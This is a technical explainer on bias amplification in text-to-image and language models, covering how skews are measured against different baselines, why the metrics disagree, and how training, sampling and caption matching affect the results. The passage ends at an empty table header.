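# Bias amplification in generative models, and why measures of bias at different levels disagree

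## What bias amplification means and how it is calculated

Bias amplification is the growth of a skew between one stage of a machine-learning system and a later one, most often between a model's training data and its output. A common example is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Women appear in about 25% of the images of engineers in its training data, but in about 10% of the images it generates when asked for an engineer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) reported both figures in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* and traced much of the gap to differences in wording between training captions and prompts.

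We would expect the pictures to show mostly men, because the training data do too. But the skew is surprisingly large. Training fits a model to its data, and a model that fitted perfectly would reproduce the 25% share of women in the data.

In this field, "bias" means a statistical skew, relative to a stated baseline, in how often a group or attribute appears or in what it appears with. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from "fairness", a term it uses only for claims about what the output ought to look like. The calculation of bias amplification relies mainly on two percentages. The training share is the percentage of training examples for a concept that show a given group (25% women, for engineers), and the generated share is the same percentage among the model's own samples (10%).

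Even when both shares are known, there are several correct ways to state the change. The women's share fell from 25% to 10%, which is a drop of 15 percentage points, or 60%. The ratio of men to women tripled, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. "The bias tripled" and "15 points" may therefore describe the same images.

### The models

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of generative model. The first is the diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise the network estimates. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method took about a thousand steps per image and that later ones can use as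 few as 20. Without changing the trained network, a user can adjust the number of steps and the strength of guidance, a technique that pushes each sample harder toward the prompt.

A text-to-image model needs a second component, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or image as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training tends to place items that appear in similar contexts near one another. Smith and colleagues point out that developers usually take a text encoder already trained on internet data and use it without training it further. If its embedding of "doctor" is already close to its embeddings of men, the skew exists before the image generator runs. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, so it also has a third component, a decoder, which expands the result to full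 size.

The second kind, the language model, takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Developers rarely release either kind of model straight after its first round of training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A language model is called a base model before this step, and the later training steps are together called post-training. Post-training typically includes supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

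### Five places to look for a skew

The engineer example compares bias in two places, the dataset and the samples. Researchers can measure bias in at least five places, each with its own methods and sources of error.

The obvious place to start measuring bias is the dataset. Researchers can count the labels in a set of labelled images, but text scraped from the web has no labels, so they count words as a stand-in for people. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the public training corpus of the language model OLMo, for 220 occupations. They drew 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted how often it appeared in the same sentence as words like "she" or "him". These counts give a rough training share, since a sentence that mentions an engineer and his wife counts as both male and female.

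Next comes the learned distribution, meaning the probabilities that the trained model itself encodes. It is easy to confuse with the third place, the samples that someone actually draws, but the two can differ a great deal. Suppose a language model has read "The engineer said that" and gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%, ignoring every other word. Drawing from those probabilities yields "she" a quarter of the time. Most systems, however, have a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The squares are 0.5625 and 0.0625, so "she" drops to 10%. A program that always takes the likeliest word never writes "she" at all. The model is the same in all three cases. (That 25 and 10 turn up again is an accident of the arithmetic and explains nothing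 about Stable Diffusion.)

A diffusion model's learned distribution is harder to determine, because we can't read the proportion of women directly from the network. We have to estimate it from generated images, and the result depends on the generation settings. Roos and colleagues ask which settings reveal what the model learned, and tentatively choose those that solve the denoising equations almost exactly, with a very large number of steps. That seems a reasonable convention, though few users run a model that way.

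Samples also need labels before anyone can count them. These usually come from an attribute classifier, a second model that labels each image or text with, say, perceived gender. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 underspecified prompts, meaning prompts that leave open the attribute under study, in this case gender. An example is "a person working as" followed by an occupation. They generated 3,217,000 images from these prompts with five models. One program found the people in each image and cropped away the background so that it would not affect the label, and another judged each person's gender. The team discarded images with no identifiable person and images that mixed men and women, about 29% of the total. They then calculated the generated share by dividing the number of female images by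 the number of female and male images together. This is a share of the images the software could sort, which differs slightly from a share of all the images the models generated.

The fourth place is inside the model. Its representation of "engineer" may lie nearer to its representations of male words than of female ones, and embedding association scores measure that nearness. These scores are called intrinsic measures, a term some researchers extend to a model's raw token probabilities. An extrinsic measure is based on what a model does in a task, such as the text it writes, the images it retrieves or the decisions it makes. Thaler and colleagues draw the same line between representations and behaviour, and they class their own counts of gendered words in OLMo's output as extrinsic.

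The last stage is the downstream task, where someone has built another system on the model, perhaps to rank job applications or caption photographs. When a pretrained model's bias carries over into such a system, it is called bias transfer. At this stage, a skew may reach people who never saw the model's own output. This stage is also the furthest from the dataset, with the most steps in between that could enlarge or shrink the skew.

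### Three baselines

Skew is measured relative to a baseline, so the meaning of "the model amplifies bias" depends on which baseline is used. The literature uses three: the training data, real-world statistics such as the share of women in an occupation, and an ideal, most often an even split.

Take some invented figures. Women are 40% of the workforce in an occupation, 25% of the training examples and 30% of the generated ones. Relative to the data, the model has reduced the skew. Relative to the workforce, it under-represents women by ten points. Someone who wants to know whether training distorts proportions will report the first, someone worried about what the pictures teach the public will report the second, and neither has made a mistake. The two are connected by a simple identity. If R is the real-world share, T the training share and G the generated share, then

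G − R = (G − T) + (T − R).

The first bracket is due to the model and everything done to it, including the sampling settings, and the second is due to the people and processes that assembled the data. Seshadri and colleagues similarly explain that comparing a model's outputs with the real world tests the data and the model together, while comparing them with the training data tests whether the model reflects that data.

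The same outputs can be scored as amplifying bias or reducing it, depending on the baseline. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, supply pronouns for sentences about occupations. They scored the same completions against four baselines, with a score above zero meaning that the model tied pronouns to occupations more strongly than the baseline did. The score was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she"; +0.091 against an even split among "he", "she" and "they"; +0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031, against the counts in English Wikipedia, one of the sources on which the underlying model had trained; and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The model is old, but the choice of baseline would affect a new model's score in the same way.

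The decision is hardest to avoid when the task is to fill in a blank in a sentence, because the blank has no right answer. No fact determines which pronoun should follow "the doctor said that", whereas there is a right answer to whether an image contains a woman.

Confusion over baselines has continued since the experiment. Roos and colleagues (2026) warn that "amplification" presupposes a baseline, which is not always the training data. Their example is a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues that compared Stable Diffusion's images with real-world statistics, and so could not show whether the model had increased the skew in its training data or only reproduced it. Smith and colleagues (2026) define amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, yet cite the Bianchi study as an example.

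Real-world statistics can serve as a baseline, but treating them as a goal requires a further argument. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. In all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations, women made up a larger share of the workers in the stories than in the US workforce. They call the labour figures a reference point and say that models need not match them. Judging the stories against an even split instead would change the result for some occupations. For example, if women hold a third of the jobs in an occupation but are 45% of its workers in the stories, the stories depart from the workforce figure but are closer to an even split.

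Researchers who do use the workforce as a standard have mostly found that the output of image models is far from it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which the results for only 8 of 43 occupations were within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

The real-world comparison can also be broken down further than a single share allows. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) starts from a gap between two groups in some outcome, such as the average income of men minus that of women, and subtracts the real gap from the gap in the model's world. Plečko proves that this difference splits into parts according to how group membership is connected to the outcome, whether directly, through intermediate variables such as education, or through background factors associated with both. The split matters for generative models because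 they have their own version of all the relationships between these variables. An ordinary prediction program takes people's education as given and predicts only income, whereas a language model that invents a person also invents that person's education. The model's overall income gap might equal the real one while the direct part is too large and the part that runs through education is too small, and comparing only the overall gaps would miss both errors.

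Using the training data as the baseline also has a drawback, because it treats the data as correct. A program that faithfully reproduces biased labels scores zero for amplification. Wang and Russakovsky tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold for calling someone high-risk. But at every realistic threshold, the two racial groups they compared had very different false positive rates (the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend). The labels come largely from arrest records, which may themselves be biased.

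### Where the measure came from

Researchers first measured amplification against training data in programs that label images, before image generators were in general use. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied two tasks. One used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the roles in it, such as the person who cooks in a cooking photo. The other used COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The programs predicted the person's gender jointly with the activity or object, which let them use correlations between labels. For example, a program can identify a blurry spatula more accurately by using evidence that someone is cooking. In the same way, it may label the person as a woman because the activity is cooking.

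"Men Also Like Shopping" defines the bias score for an activity and a group as the number of times the two occur together divided by the number of times the activity occurs with any group. Men filled the cook's role in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the trained model's predictions on new images. The paper's abstract instead reports the gap between women and men, which roughly doubled from 33% to 68%. To get one number for the whole dataset, the paper takes the group with more than half of each activity's training examples and averages the growth in that group's proportion from training data to predictions.

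The average amplification was 0.050 on imSitu and 0.036 on COCO, or about five and four percentage points. Some verbs shifted much more. "Serving" went from 40% men in the training data to 12% in the predictions, and "tuning" went from 88% men to 100%. Activities with a training bias above 0.7 were amplified by 0.072 on average, more than the rest. The team also built a correction that pushed predictions back toward the training proportions. On held-out test images, it cut the average amplification by about 40% on imSitu and nearly half on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy.

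The 2024 survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* explains that the idea of amplification caught on because it needs no prior view about parity between groups. A program that labels men and women at different rates is at fault only if those rates differ from the rates in the data. That is nearly true of the 2017 formula, but the formula does assume parity when it uses one half as the threshold for deciding which group an activity "favours". This causes problems whenever one group is more common than the other.

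Wang and Russakovsky found the problem in the original predictions, which Zhao's team had released. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO but appear in only 56% of its images with ovens, so they are underrepresented in those images. The formula nevertheless treats ovens as associated with men, because they appear in more than half of those images. In the trained model's predictions, men's share of the oven images fell by ten percentage points. The model had strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula counted the change as a reduction in bias.

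A second flaw is that the 2017 score can differ between two programs that make the same number of mistakes, even when every mistake follows the stereotype. If 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting, women are 80% of the painters. One program labels every woman correctly but misses the 10 men who are painting, so women become 100% of the predicted painters and the score is +0.2. Another labels every man correctly but wrongly labels the 10 other women as painting, so women become 50 of 60 predicted painters, or 83%, and the score is only +0.033.

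The third flaw, which gave the 2021 measure its name, is that the 2017 score does not distinguish the direction of an error. If "man" and "keyboard" appear together too often in the predictions, either the man led the program to predict a keyboard, or the keyboard led it to predict a man. Wang and Russakovsky therefore compute a separate score for each direction. The first, the group-to-task measure, holds the true group fixed and compares the predicted rate of the task with the real rate. For women and painting, the difference is the fraction of women the program labels as painting minus the fraction who are. The second holds the true task fixed and makes the same comparison for the predicted group. In both, the sign depends on whether the group and task occur together more often than they would by chance, given how common each is, which fixes the oven problem. The new scores also fix the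 painting problem, since both of the programs above score 0.1 on the group-to-task measure.

For keyboards, the separation showed that the amplification came from errors in predicting gender. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, yet the program detected keyboards less often than it should have when a man was present. When there was a keyboard, it predicted "man" 78% of the time, against a true 70%. Across COCO, it labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Much of the original finding on COCO was due to the choice of cut-off. Adjusting it so that the overall proportion of men was correct lowered the 2017 amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 for the purpose-built correction.

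Both papers concern recognition systems, whose answers one can check against a photograph, but the distinction between directions also applies to generators. A prompt that names an occupation and leaves gender open tests the effect of task on group, and nearly all occupational studies of image models use prompts of this kind. A prompt that names a woman and leaves her activity open tests the effect of group on task, and there is no reason to expect the two results to agree. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) lists later measures, including separate ones for recommender systems and image captions, a directional measure for several attributes at once (which cannot distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease), and another based on how well one variable predicts the other.

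### Turning two shares into one number

Studies of generative models mostly use something simpler. Let T be the women's training share for an occupation and G their generated share, both in percent. One formula measures how much further the output lies from an even split than the data did:

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, this is 40 − 25, or +15. Seshadri and colleagues average this measure over occupations. A positive value means that a male-dominated occupation became more male or a female-dominated one more female.

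A second formula drops the reference to balance and takes the signed difference:

G − T

For engineers this is −15. Thaler and colleagues average it over their 220 occupations. The sign follows the share of women, whatever the job's stereotype, and they call positive values "amplification" and negative ones "de-amplification". A base model that makes male-dominated jobs even more male therefore "de-amplifies" women in their terms, although most readers would say that it amplifies bias.

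For a single occupation whose share stays on the same side of 50%, the two formulas differ by at most a sign. They can contradict each other when scores are averaged over many occupations or when a share crosses the midpoint. A third possible measure is the change in the proportion of bias-aligned samples, which are those that show the pairing dominant in the data, such as a male surgeon where most surgeons in the data are men. The table gives all three measures for some invented cases, with scores averaged where there are two occupations.

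| Women's share, training → generated (%) | Distance from balance | Signed difference | Change in bias-aligned share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 → 20 and 70 → 80 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 40 → 30 and 60 → 50 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 40 → 60 | 0 | +20 | −20 |
| 25 → 90 | +15 | +65 | −65 |

In the first row, both stereotypes have become stronger. The average distance from balance increases, but the signed difference averages to zero because women's share falls ten points in one occupation and rises ten points in the other. In the second row, women's share falls ten points in both occupations, as it would in a general drift toward men. The signed difference shows this drift, but the average change in distance from balance is zero because one occupation moves away from balance and the other reaches it. The first formula therefore detects stronger stereotypes but misses an overall tilt, while the second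 does the opposite. A study that reports only one of them leaves the other kind of change unmeasured.

In the third row, an occupation goes from 40% women to 60%, so the majority changes but the distance from balance does not. When women go from minority to majority, the first formula becomes G + T − 100, which is zero for any pair that adds up to 100, including 5 → 95. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out occupations whose majority reverses. This keeps the average interpretable, but the average then describes only the occupations that kept the same majority. The bias-aligned share does reflect a reversal, because it falls when the majority changes, but it can count a new imbalance as an improvement. In the last row, an occupation that goes from 25% women to 90% counts as a large reduction in bias, though the output is more lopsided than the data were.

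This happens with real models. For business and finance jobs, Thaler and colleagues put the average distance from an even split at 26 points in the Dolma corpus and 23 points in the output of OLMo 7B Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the model. By distance from balance, almost nothing changed. The signed difference for the same jobs was +46. The output had gone from mostly men to mostly women and landed nearly as far from the middle on the other side. (The two scores count slightly different things, words in one case and whole documents in the other, so the comparison is rough. A discrepancy of that size does not depend on it.)

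Unlike the first formula, the signed difference does not depend on the choice of ideal. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define bias as the gap between an observed share and the share in an ideal reference distribution, I. The bias of the output is G − I and the bias of the data is T − I, so subtracting the second from the first leaves G − T, whatever the value of I. If we subtract the absolute values instead, the result depends on I. A shift from 30% women in the data to 40% in the output is then a ten-point improvement if the ideal is 50%, but a ten-point deterioration if the ideal is a workforce share of 30%. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the shift without its sign, which suits attributes like hair colour, where neither direction is better. But errors then no longer cancel, and random variation alone produces an average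 above zero, so a small positive score needs to be compared with what sampling noise would give.

All of these numbers are noisy, so they should be reported with an interval, which is easy to calculate for the bias-aligned share. Roos and colleagues write this share as ρ (rho), with one value for the dataset and one for the model. To estimate the model's value, they generate N images for a concept, count the k that are bias-aligned, and divide k by N. Each image is like a toss of a weighted coin, so k follows a binomial distribution, and the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives a range for the true share. A 95% interval contains every value of the share for which the chance of a count of k or higher and the chance of a count of k or lower are both at least 2.5%.

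Suppose men are 85% of the surgeons in a dataset and 90 of 100 generated surgeons. The 95% confidence interval for the generated share runs from about 82% to 95%, which includes 85%, so these images do not establish amplification. With 900 men out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%, which excludes 85% and supports a claim of amplification. Differences of five points are common in this literature, and a few dozen images per prompt cannot detect them.

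The interval for comparing the model with the dataset treats the dataset's share as exact, which is reasonable when researchers have built the dataset themselves. One of the datasets Roos's team used was a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In that set, 90% of the training images had the colour assigned to their digit, so the dataset's ρ was 0.9 by construction. The team did not estimate a dataset value for Stable Diffusion, because captions and prompts differ too much for a quick count to be meaningful. They reported only how the model's share changed with the settings.

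The interval also doesn't cover errors in the labels. If an attribute classifier mislabels some women as men, labeling more images won't reduce its error rate. Zhang and colleagues run the same classifier on real and generated images, hoping its errors will largely cancel when they subtract one result from the other. This works to the extent that the classifier errs equally often on both.

The interval also describes only one trained model. Wang and Russakovsky trained image classifiers five times each, varying only the random starting point, and found that accuracy barely changed but bias scores varied too much to rank three network designs by fairness. They recommended reporting error bars across training runs. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 had reported a fairness measure without any error bars. Retraining takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for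 a large generative model, so most figures for large generative models come from a single training run.

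## What training does to the proportions in the data

Training penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities, and the lowest penalty goes to a model that reproduces the proportions in its data. Suppose that 70% of the surgeons in a text corpus are men, and that nothing else in the text helps to tell the men from the women. A language model that gives "he" a probability of q incurs a penalty of −log q whenever the next word is "he" and −log(1 − q) whenever it is "she". Its average penalty is

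−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. At q = 0.9 the model does slightly better on the men and much worse on the women, and the average rises from 0.61 to 0.76.

The same holds for diffusion models, though it is harder to see. They are trained to guess the clean image under the noise, and the best guess is an average of all the images it could be, weighted by how likely each one is. If each image is reduced to a single number, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, the best guess when the noise hides everything is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This lean toward +1 is why 70% of the samples are men. A network that guessed 0.5 instead, with matching errors at lower noise levels, would generate 75% men. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) explains that with perfect guesses and an exact sampler, the samples follow the training distribution. Roos and colleagues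 therefore treat replicating a dataset's bias as the expected result.

Real networks have limited capacity, data and training time, so their predictions are never perfect. But even a perfectly fitted model can amplify bias, depending on how a program turns the model's probabilities into answers.

### The likeliest answer and the random draw

If the data is 70% men and 30% women and there is no other clue, a program that always picks the most likely answer outputs "man" every time, while one that draws at random from the same probabilities outputs about 70% men and 30% women.

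Classifiers normally pick the most likely answer because that makes them more accurate. If 70% of the examples are men, always answering "man" is right 70% of the time, while drawing answers at random in those proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so grading a classifier on accuracy rewards amplification in this case.

A photograph usually contains some clue to the person's gender, and the result depends on how reliable the clue is. Suppose it points to the correct gender 65% of the time, for men and women alike. Among 100 surgeons, it points to "woman" for about 20 of the 30 women and about 25 of the 70 men. "Man" is therefore the better guess even when the clue points to "woman", so the program still labels all 100 as men. If the clue is right 80% of the time, it points to "woman" for 24 women and 14 men, and the program does better by following it. It then labels 62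 surgeons as men, fewer than the actual 70. So picking the most likely answer amplifies a skew when the evidence in the image is weak compared with the imbalance in the data, and can reduce the skew when the evidence is strong.

This largely explains why researchers first found amplification in classifiers. Generators usually draw their outputs at random, so they lack this source of amplification unless a setting such as low temperature or strong guidance concentrates the samples on likely outcomes.

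### When a classifier uses the group as a clue

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran the first controlled study of when classifiers amplify bias, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took small images of clothes, animals and objects from standard datasets and divided the categories at random into two classes, A and B. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in class A and 80% of those in class B, so colour predicted class well despite having no causal connection to it. A classifier that used only colour would put every inverted image in class B, where 80% of them belong, and would score 0.2 on the group-to-task measure borrowed from Wang and Russakovsky.

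Early in training, the networks behaved rather like that program. They quickly became accurate on images with the common pairing of colour and class but did badly on the rest, so amplification was high. Amplification fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly whenever the training schedule reduced the size of the updates.

Hall's team suspected that this happened because inversion is easier to recognise than the object. To check, they had the networks predict inversion and used the object to determine the group. Early training now reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. They also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and varied which was more visible. When the group picture was faint, the networks reduced the bias. Once it became the more visible one, amplification rose and eventually turned positive. These tests are good evidence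 that classifiers amplify bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

Amplification was lowest in networks of intermediate capacity and higher in smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on the easy clue, while a large one can learn both clues and uses the group to become more confident. Minimising amplification took nearly three times as much weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as maximising accuracy. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but amplification was also low with very small training sets, perhaps because the networks never learned the correlation.

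These experiments tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups. The finding about relative difficulty doesn't directly apply to a generator without a prompt, because it doesn't have to infer a class from a picture. The finding that networks learn some things earlier than others might still apply.

### What a model learns first

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why training favours the majority at first. They split the total loss, the quantity that training minimises, into a part L₁ from the majority and a part L₀ from the minority. If the minority is small and not very varied, L₀ barely affects the total. The weights that minimise the total loss are then very close to those that minimise L₁ alone, which ignore the minority completely. Training moves in steps proportional to the slope of the loss, and the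 loss is almost flat between these two points, so training takes a long time to get from the weights that ignore the minority to those that minimise the total loss.

In one experiment, the minority made up about 3% of the images. The team first trained a network on the majority alone and then on all the data. The network needed another 469 passes through the data on average, compared with a few hundred in a standard training run, although its weights changed by only about 0.6%.

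Diffusion models, like the predictors in that work, learn some parts of the data before others. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified diffusion model and found that variety within a class matters most to this order. The model learns the more varied class first and, if training goes on too long, also starts to memorise it first. They checked the prediction about memorising by training ordinary diffusion models on pictures of sneakers, the least varied class in a clothing dataset, mixed with one other kind of item. The models began to copy training pictures of coats and bags before those of sneakers.

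The proportions in the data affect this order and can reverse it. In the theory, the model learns a rarer class later but memorises it sooner, so no single stopping time suits every class. This result is about timing and quality, though, and a model that draws sneakers badly can still draw the right number of them.

Song, Gim and Choi (2025), in *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation*, do report that models trained the standard way generated classes in the wrong proportions. They studied flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, on datasets whose rarest class had a hundredth or a thousandth as many images as the most common. The models also produced poor images of the rare classes.

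A change in the training procedure can also provably amplify a skew by itself. Flow matching pairs each training image with a sample of noise, and one method of choosing the pairs gives less weight to images that are harder to match, which tend to be the rare ones. A model that fits those pairs perfectly therefore exaggerates the skew in the data. Giving the underweighted images more weight in the loss restores the original proportions. The claim that a perfect fit reproduces the data thus depends on the training procedure giving every image equal weight.

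### Generators without prompts or guidance

Zhang and colleagues studied how far proportions drift when a generator is trained in the usual way, removing as many complications as they could. They trained diffusion models, without prompts or guidance, on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", and DeepFashion has about 800,000 photographs of clothes. For comparison, they also trained BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older design in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

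The team generated 10,000 images from each saved version of a model. An attribute classifier, trained on the same dataset, labelled these images and a set of real images held out from training. For each attribute, they took the absolute difference between the share of generated images and the share of real images labelled with it, then averaged these differences over the attributes.

In the large diffusion models, the average shift for attributes that are mostly either present or absent, such as eyeglasses or stripes, was only 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes on a spectrum, such as "young" or "loose", the lowest averages during training were 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 on DeepFashion. Random variation doesn't explain all of these shifts, because samples of 10,000 real images differed much less from the full set. A second classifier with a different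 architecture gave similar results on CelebA.

BigGAN's shifts on CelebA were considerably larger than the large diffusion model's, although its images scored about as well on a standard measure of quality and variety. A good score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model preserves the proportions in its training data. Zhang's team suggest that mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to leave out some kinds of image, may explain BigGAN's result. A smaller diffusion model also shifted more than the large one.

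None of these figures shows amplification, because the measure is unsigned. The average would be the same if every shift had made the output more balanced. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) provides some evidence on direction. It examined two other GANs trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA and found that both were less biased than their training data.

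The small averages can also mislead. A drop from 2% to 1.3% is only 0.7 points, but it removes about a third of the people with that attribute. On DeepFashion, the clear-cut group contains only seven attributes, and for two of them, leather and square necklines, the classifier missed every real example in its validation set. It was still about 98% or 99% accurate, because hardly any garment has either. If a classifier almost never detects an attribute, it will measure a share near zero in both the real and generated images, and therefore almost no shift, whatever the generator does. The CelebA figure is more trustworthy because its clear-cut attributes include "male", which the classifier labelled correctly 98% of the time.

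### Why the boundary matters

Zhang and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of attribute to the classifier. For each image, the classifier computes a raw score for an attribute such as "smiling", and labels the attribute as present if the score is above a fixed boundary. Many faces score near the boundary for smiling, because many people half-smile, but few do for eyeglasses.

If generated faces smile very slightly less than real ones, so that every score drops by a small amount δ, the share of "smiling" faces falls by the fraction of images that cross the boundary. That fraction is roughly δ times the density of scores there. A drop of 0.3 changes the label of about 3% of images if the density is 0.1, but only 0.3% if it is 0.01. When many scores lie near the boundary, a slight change in every image can therefore change the count sizeably, even though no distinct group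 of people has become rarer. The overall distance between the real and generated scores was generally low, which fits small drifts better than a large transfer of images from one well-separated group to another.

The result is partly circular. Zhang's team sorted attributes into the two kinds by this same density, with 0.01 as the dividing line, so the larger shifts for "spectrum" attributes are not independent evidence that vagueness causes the shifts. The team does cite a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues in which two people labelled 1,000 CelebA images. The annotators mostly agreed on the attributes that Zhang's team call clear-cut and disagreed more on the "spectrum" ones.

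### When classifier errors create a gap

The boundary argument takes the classifier's scores at face value. Classifiers also make mistakes, and these can produce a shift where none exists. Let p be the true share of an attribute, d the detection rate (how often the classifier says yes when the attribute is present) and f the false-alarm rate (how often it says yes when the attribute is absent). The measured share is

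m = d·p + f·(1 − p)

If d and f are the same for real and generated images, the measured gap is (d − f) times the true gap. Equal errors can therefore shrink a gap but can't create one, which is the reason to run the same classifier on both sets.

But the error rates may differ, since generated images can be blurrier or odd in other ways. Suppose that the true share is 20% in both sets:

| | True share | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Measured share |
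| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real images | 20% | 95% | 5% | 19% + 4% = 23% |
| Generated images | 20% | 85% | 2% | 17% + 1.6% = 18.6% |

The result is a gap of 4.4 points between two sets with identical proportions, which is larger than the average shift Zhang and colleagues found for spectrum attributes on CelebA. Their shifts may still be real, but ruling out artefacts would take hand-labelled generated images, which they didn't have.

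Teo and colleagues labeled generated images by hand, about 9,000 from each of their two GANs. In one set, 64.2% of the faces were women's. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at about 61%, a relative error of 5%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements smaller than this error.

The remedy is to solve the formula for the true share:

p = (m − f) / (d − f)

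With this correction, the estimate rose to 63.8%. Teo and colleagues took the error rates from real images and found them close enough to the rates on generated ones. When the rates differ too much, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Applying the real-image rates to the generated set in the table lowers the estimate from 18.6% to 15.1%, further from the true 20%.

### Skew from balanced data

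Khilar studied diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures divided equally among ten classes, such as horses and trucks. These classes are much easier to label than a smile, and the classifier used to count the generated images is 98.4% accurate on real ones. The training data had no majority class to favour, but the models still generated some classes too often. EDM, a model from NVIDIA, produced too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. With its default sampler, class frequencies were off by about 10% on average, so a class with a tenth of the training images might get 9% or 11% of the output. This one-point error is close to what Zhang's team found for clear-cut attributes, but chance alone would put the frequencies off by only about 2%. An older model, DDPM, did far worse, with frogs making up 19% of its images and dogs and ships only about 6% each.

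Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Position* what share of women the training data should contain for an image model to match the workforce in a given profession. They answer that using the target share itself is "insufficient", and that no existing training method produces the desired result. This seems right for complete text-to-image systems. However, the studies they cite include the 2017 work on classifiers, Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of captions with prompts, and Roos and colleagues' sampling experiments. In all of these, something other than the fit to the data also affects the outcome.

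Khilar came close to a chosen target by steering the sampler instead of changing the training. At each sampling step, a classifier nudged the image toward classes that the model generated too rarely. According to that same classifier, two rounds of adjustment reduced the imbalance to about the level expected by chance, with no loss of image quality, but a separate classifier showed that more than a third of the excess over chance remained.

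## How prompts and captions change the comparison

The captions used to train text-to-image models rarely contain only an occupation. They may also mention the person's name, clothes or gender, and the share of women in the matching images depends on those details. Before we can say that a model has amplified a skew, we need to know which training captions to compare its prompts with.

Seshadri and colleagues studied this question in versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Both versions were trained on images with English captions from LAION-5B, a public dataset collected from the web, so the team could search the training data for each occupation.

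### Matching captions to prompts

The team chose 62 occupations and four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, and photos of the person smiling and at work. None of the prompts mentioned gender. The team generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, or 124,000 per version. For the training shares, they randomly sampled 500 captions that named each occupation, along with the accompanying images.

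The same programs filtered and labeled both sets. A face detector selected images with exactly one face, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the person's gender. The team dropped any image for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. In a check on 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority vote of seven people.

The 25% and 10% figures for engineers come from the paper's opening illustration. In the detailed results, women make up 20.6% of the training images of engineers and 0% to 10.6% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt and version.

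Across all occupations and prompts, the average distance from an even split grew by 12.57 percentage points in version 1.4. But the prompts didn't reveal the person's gender, while about 60% of the captions did, through a word like "woman", a pronoun or a first name. When the team removed those captions from the training sample and kept the same generated images, the growth fell to 8.66 points.

Captions also differed from prompts in meaning. Many captions with the word "president" referred to the head of a company or a local association, while the model usually drew a head of state. To find better matches, the team computed embeddings of the prompts and of all the captions that named an occupation, then took the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Most of the "president" images in this sample showed world leaders. This change alone reduced the growth to 6.76 points. Also removing gendered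 captions reduced it to 4.35.

| Training captions used for comparison | Growth in version 1.4 (points) | Growth in version 1.5 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
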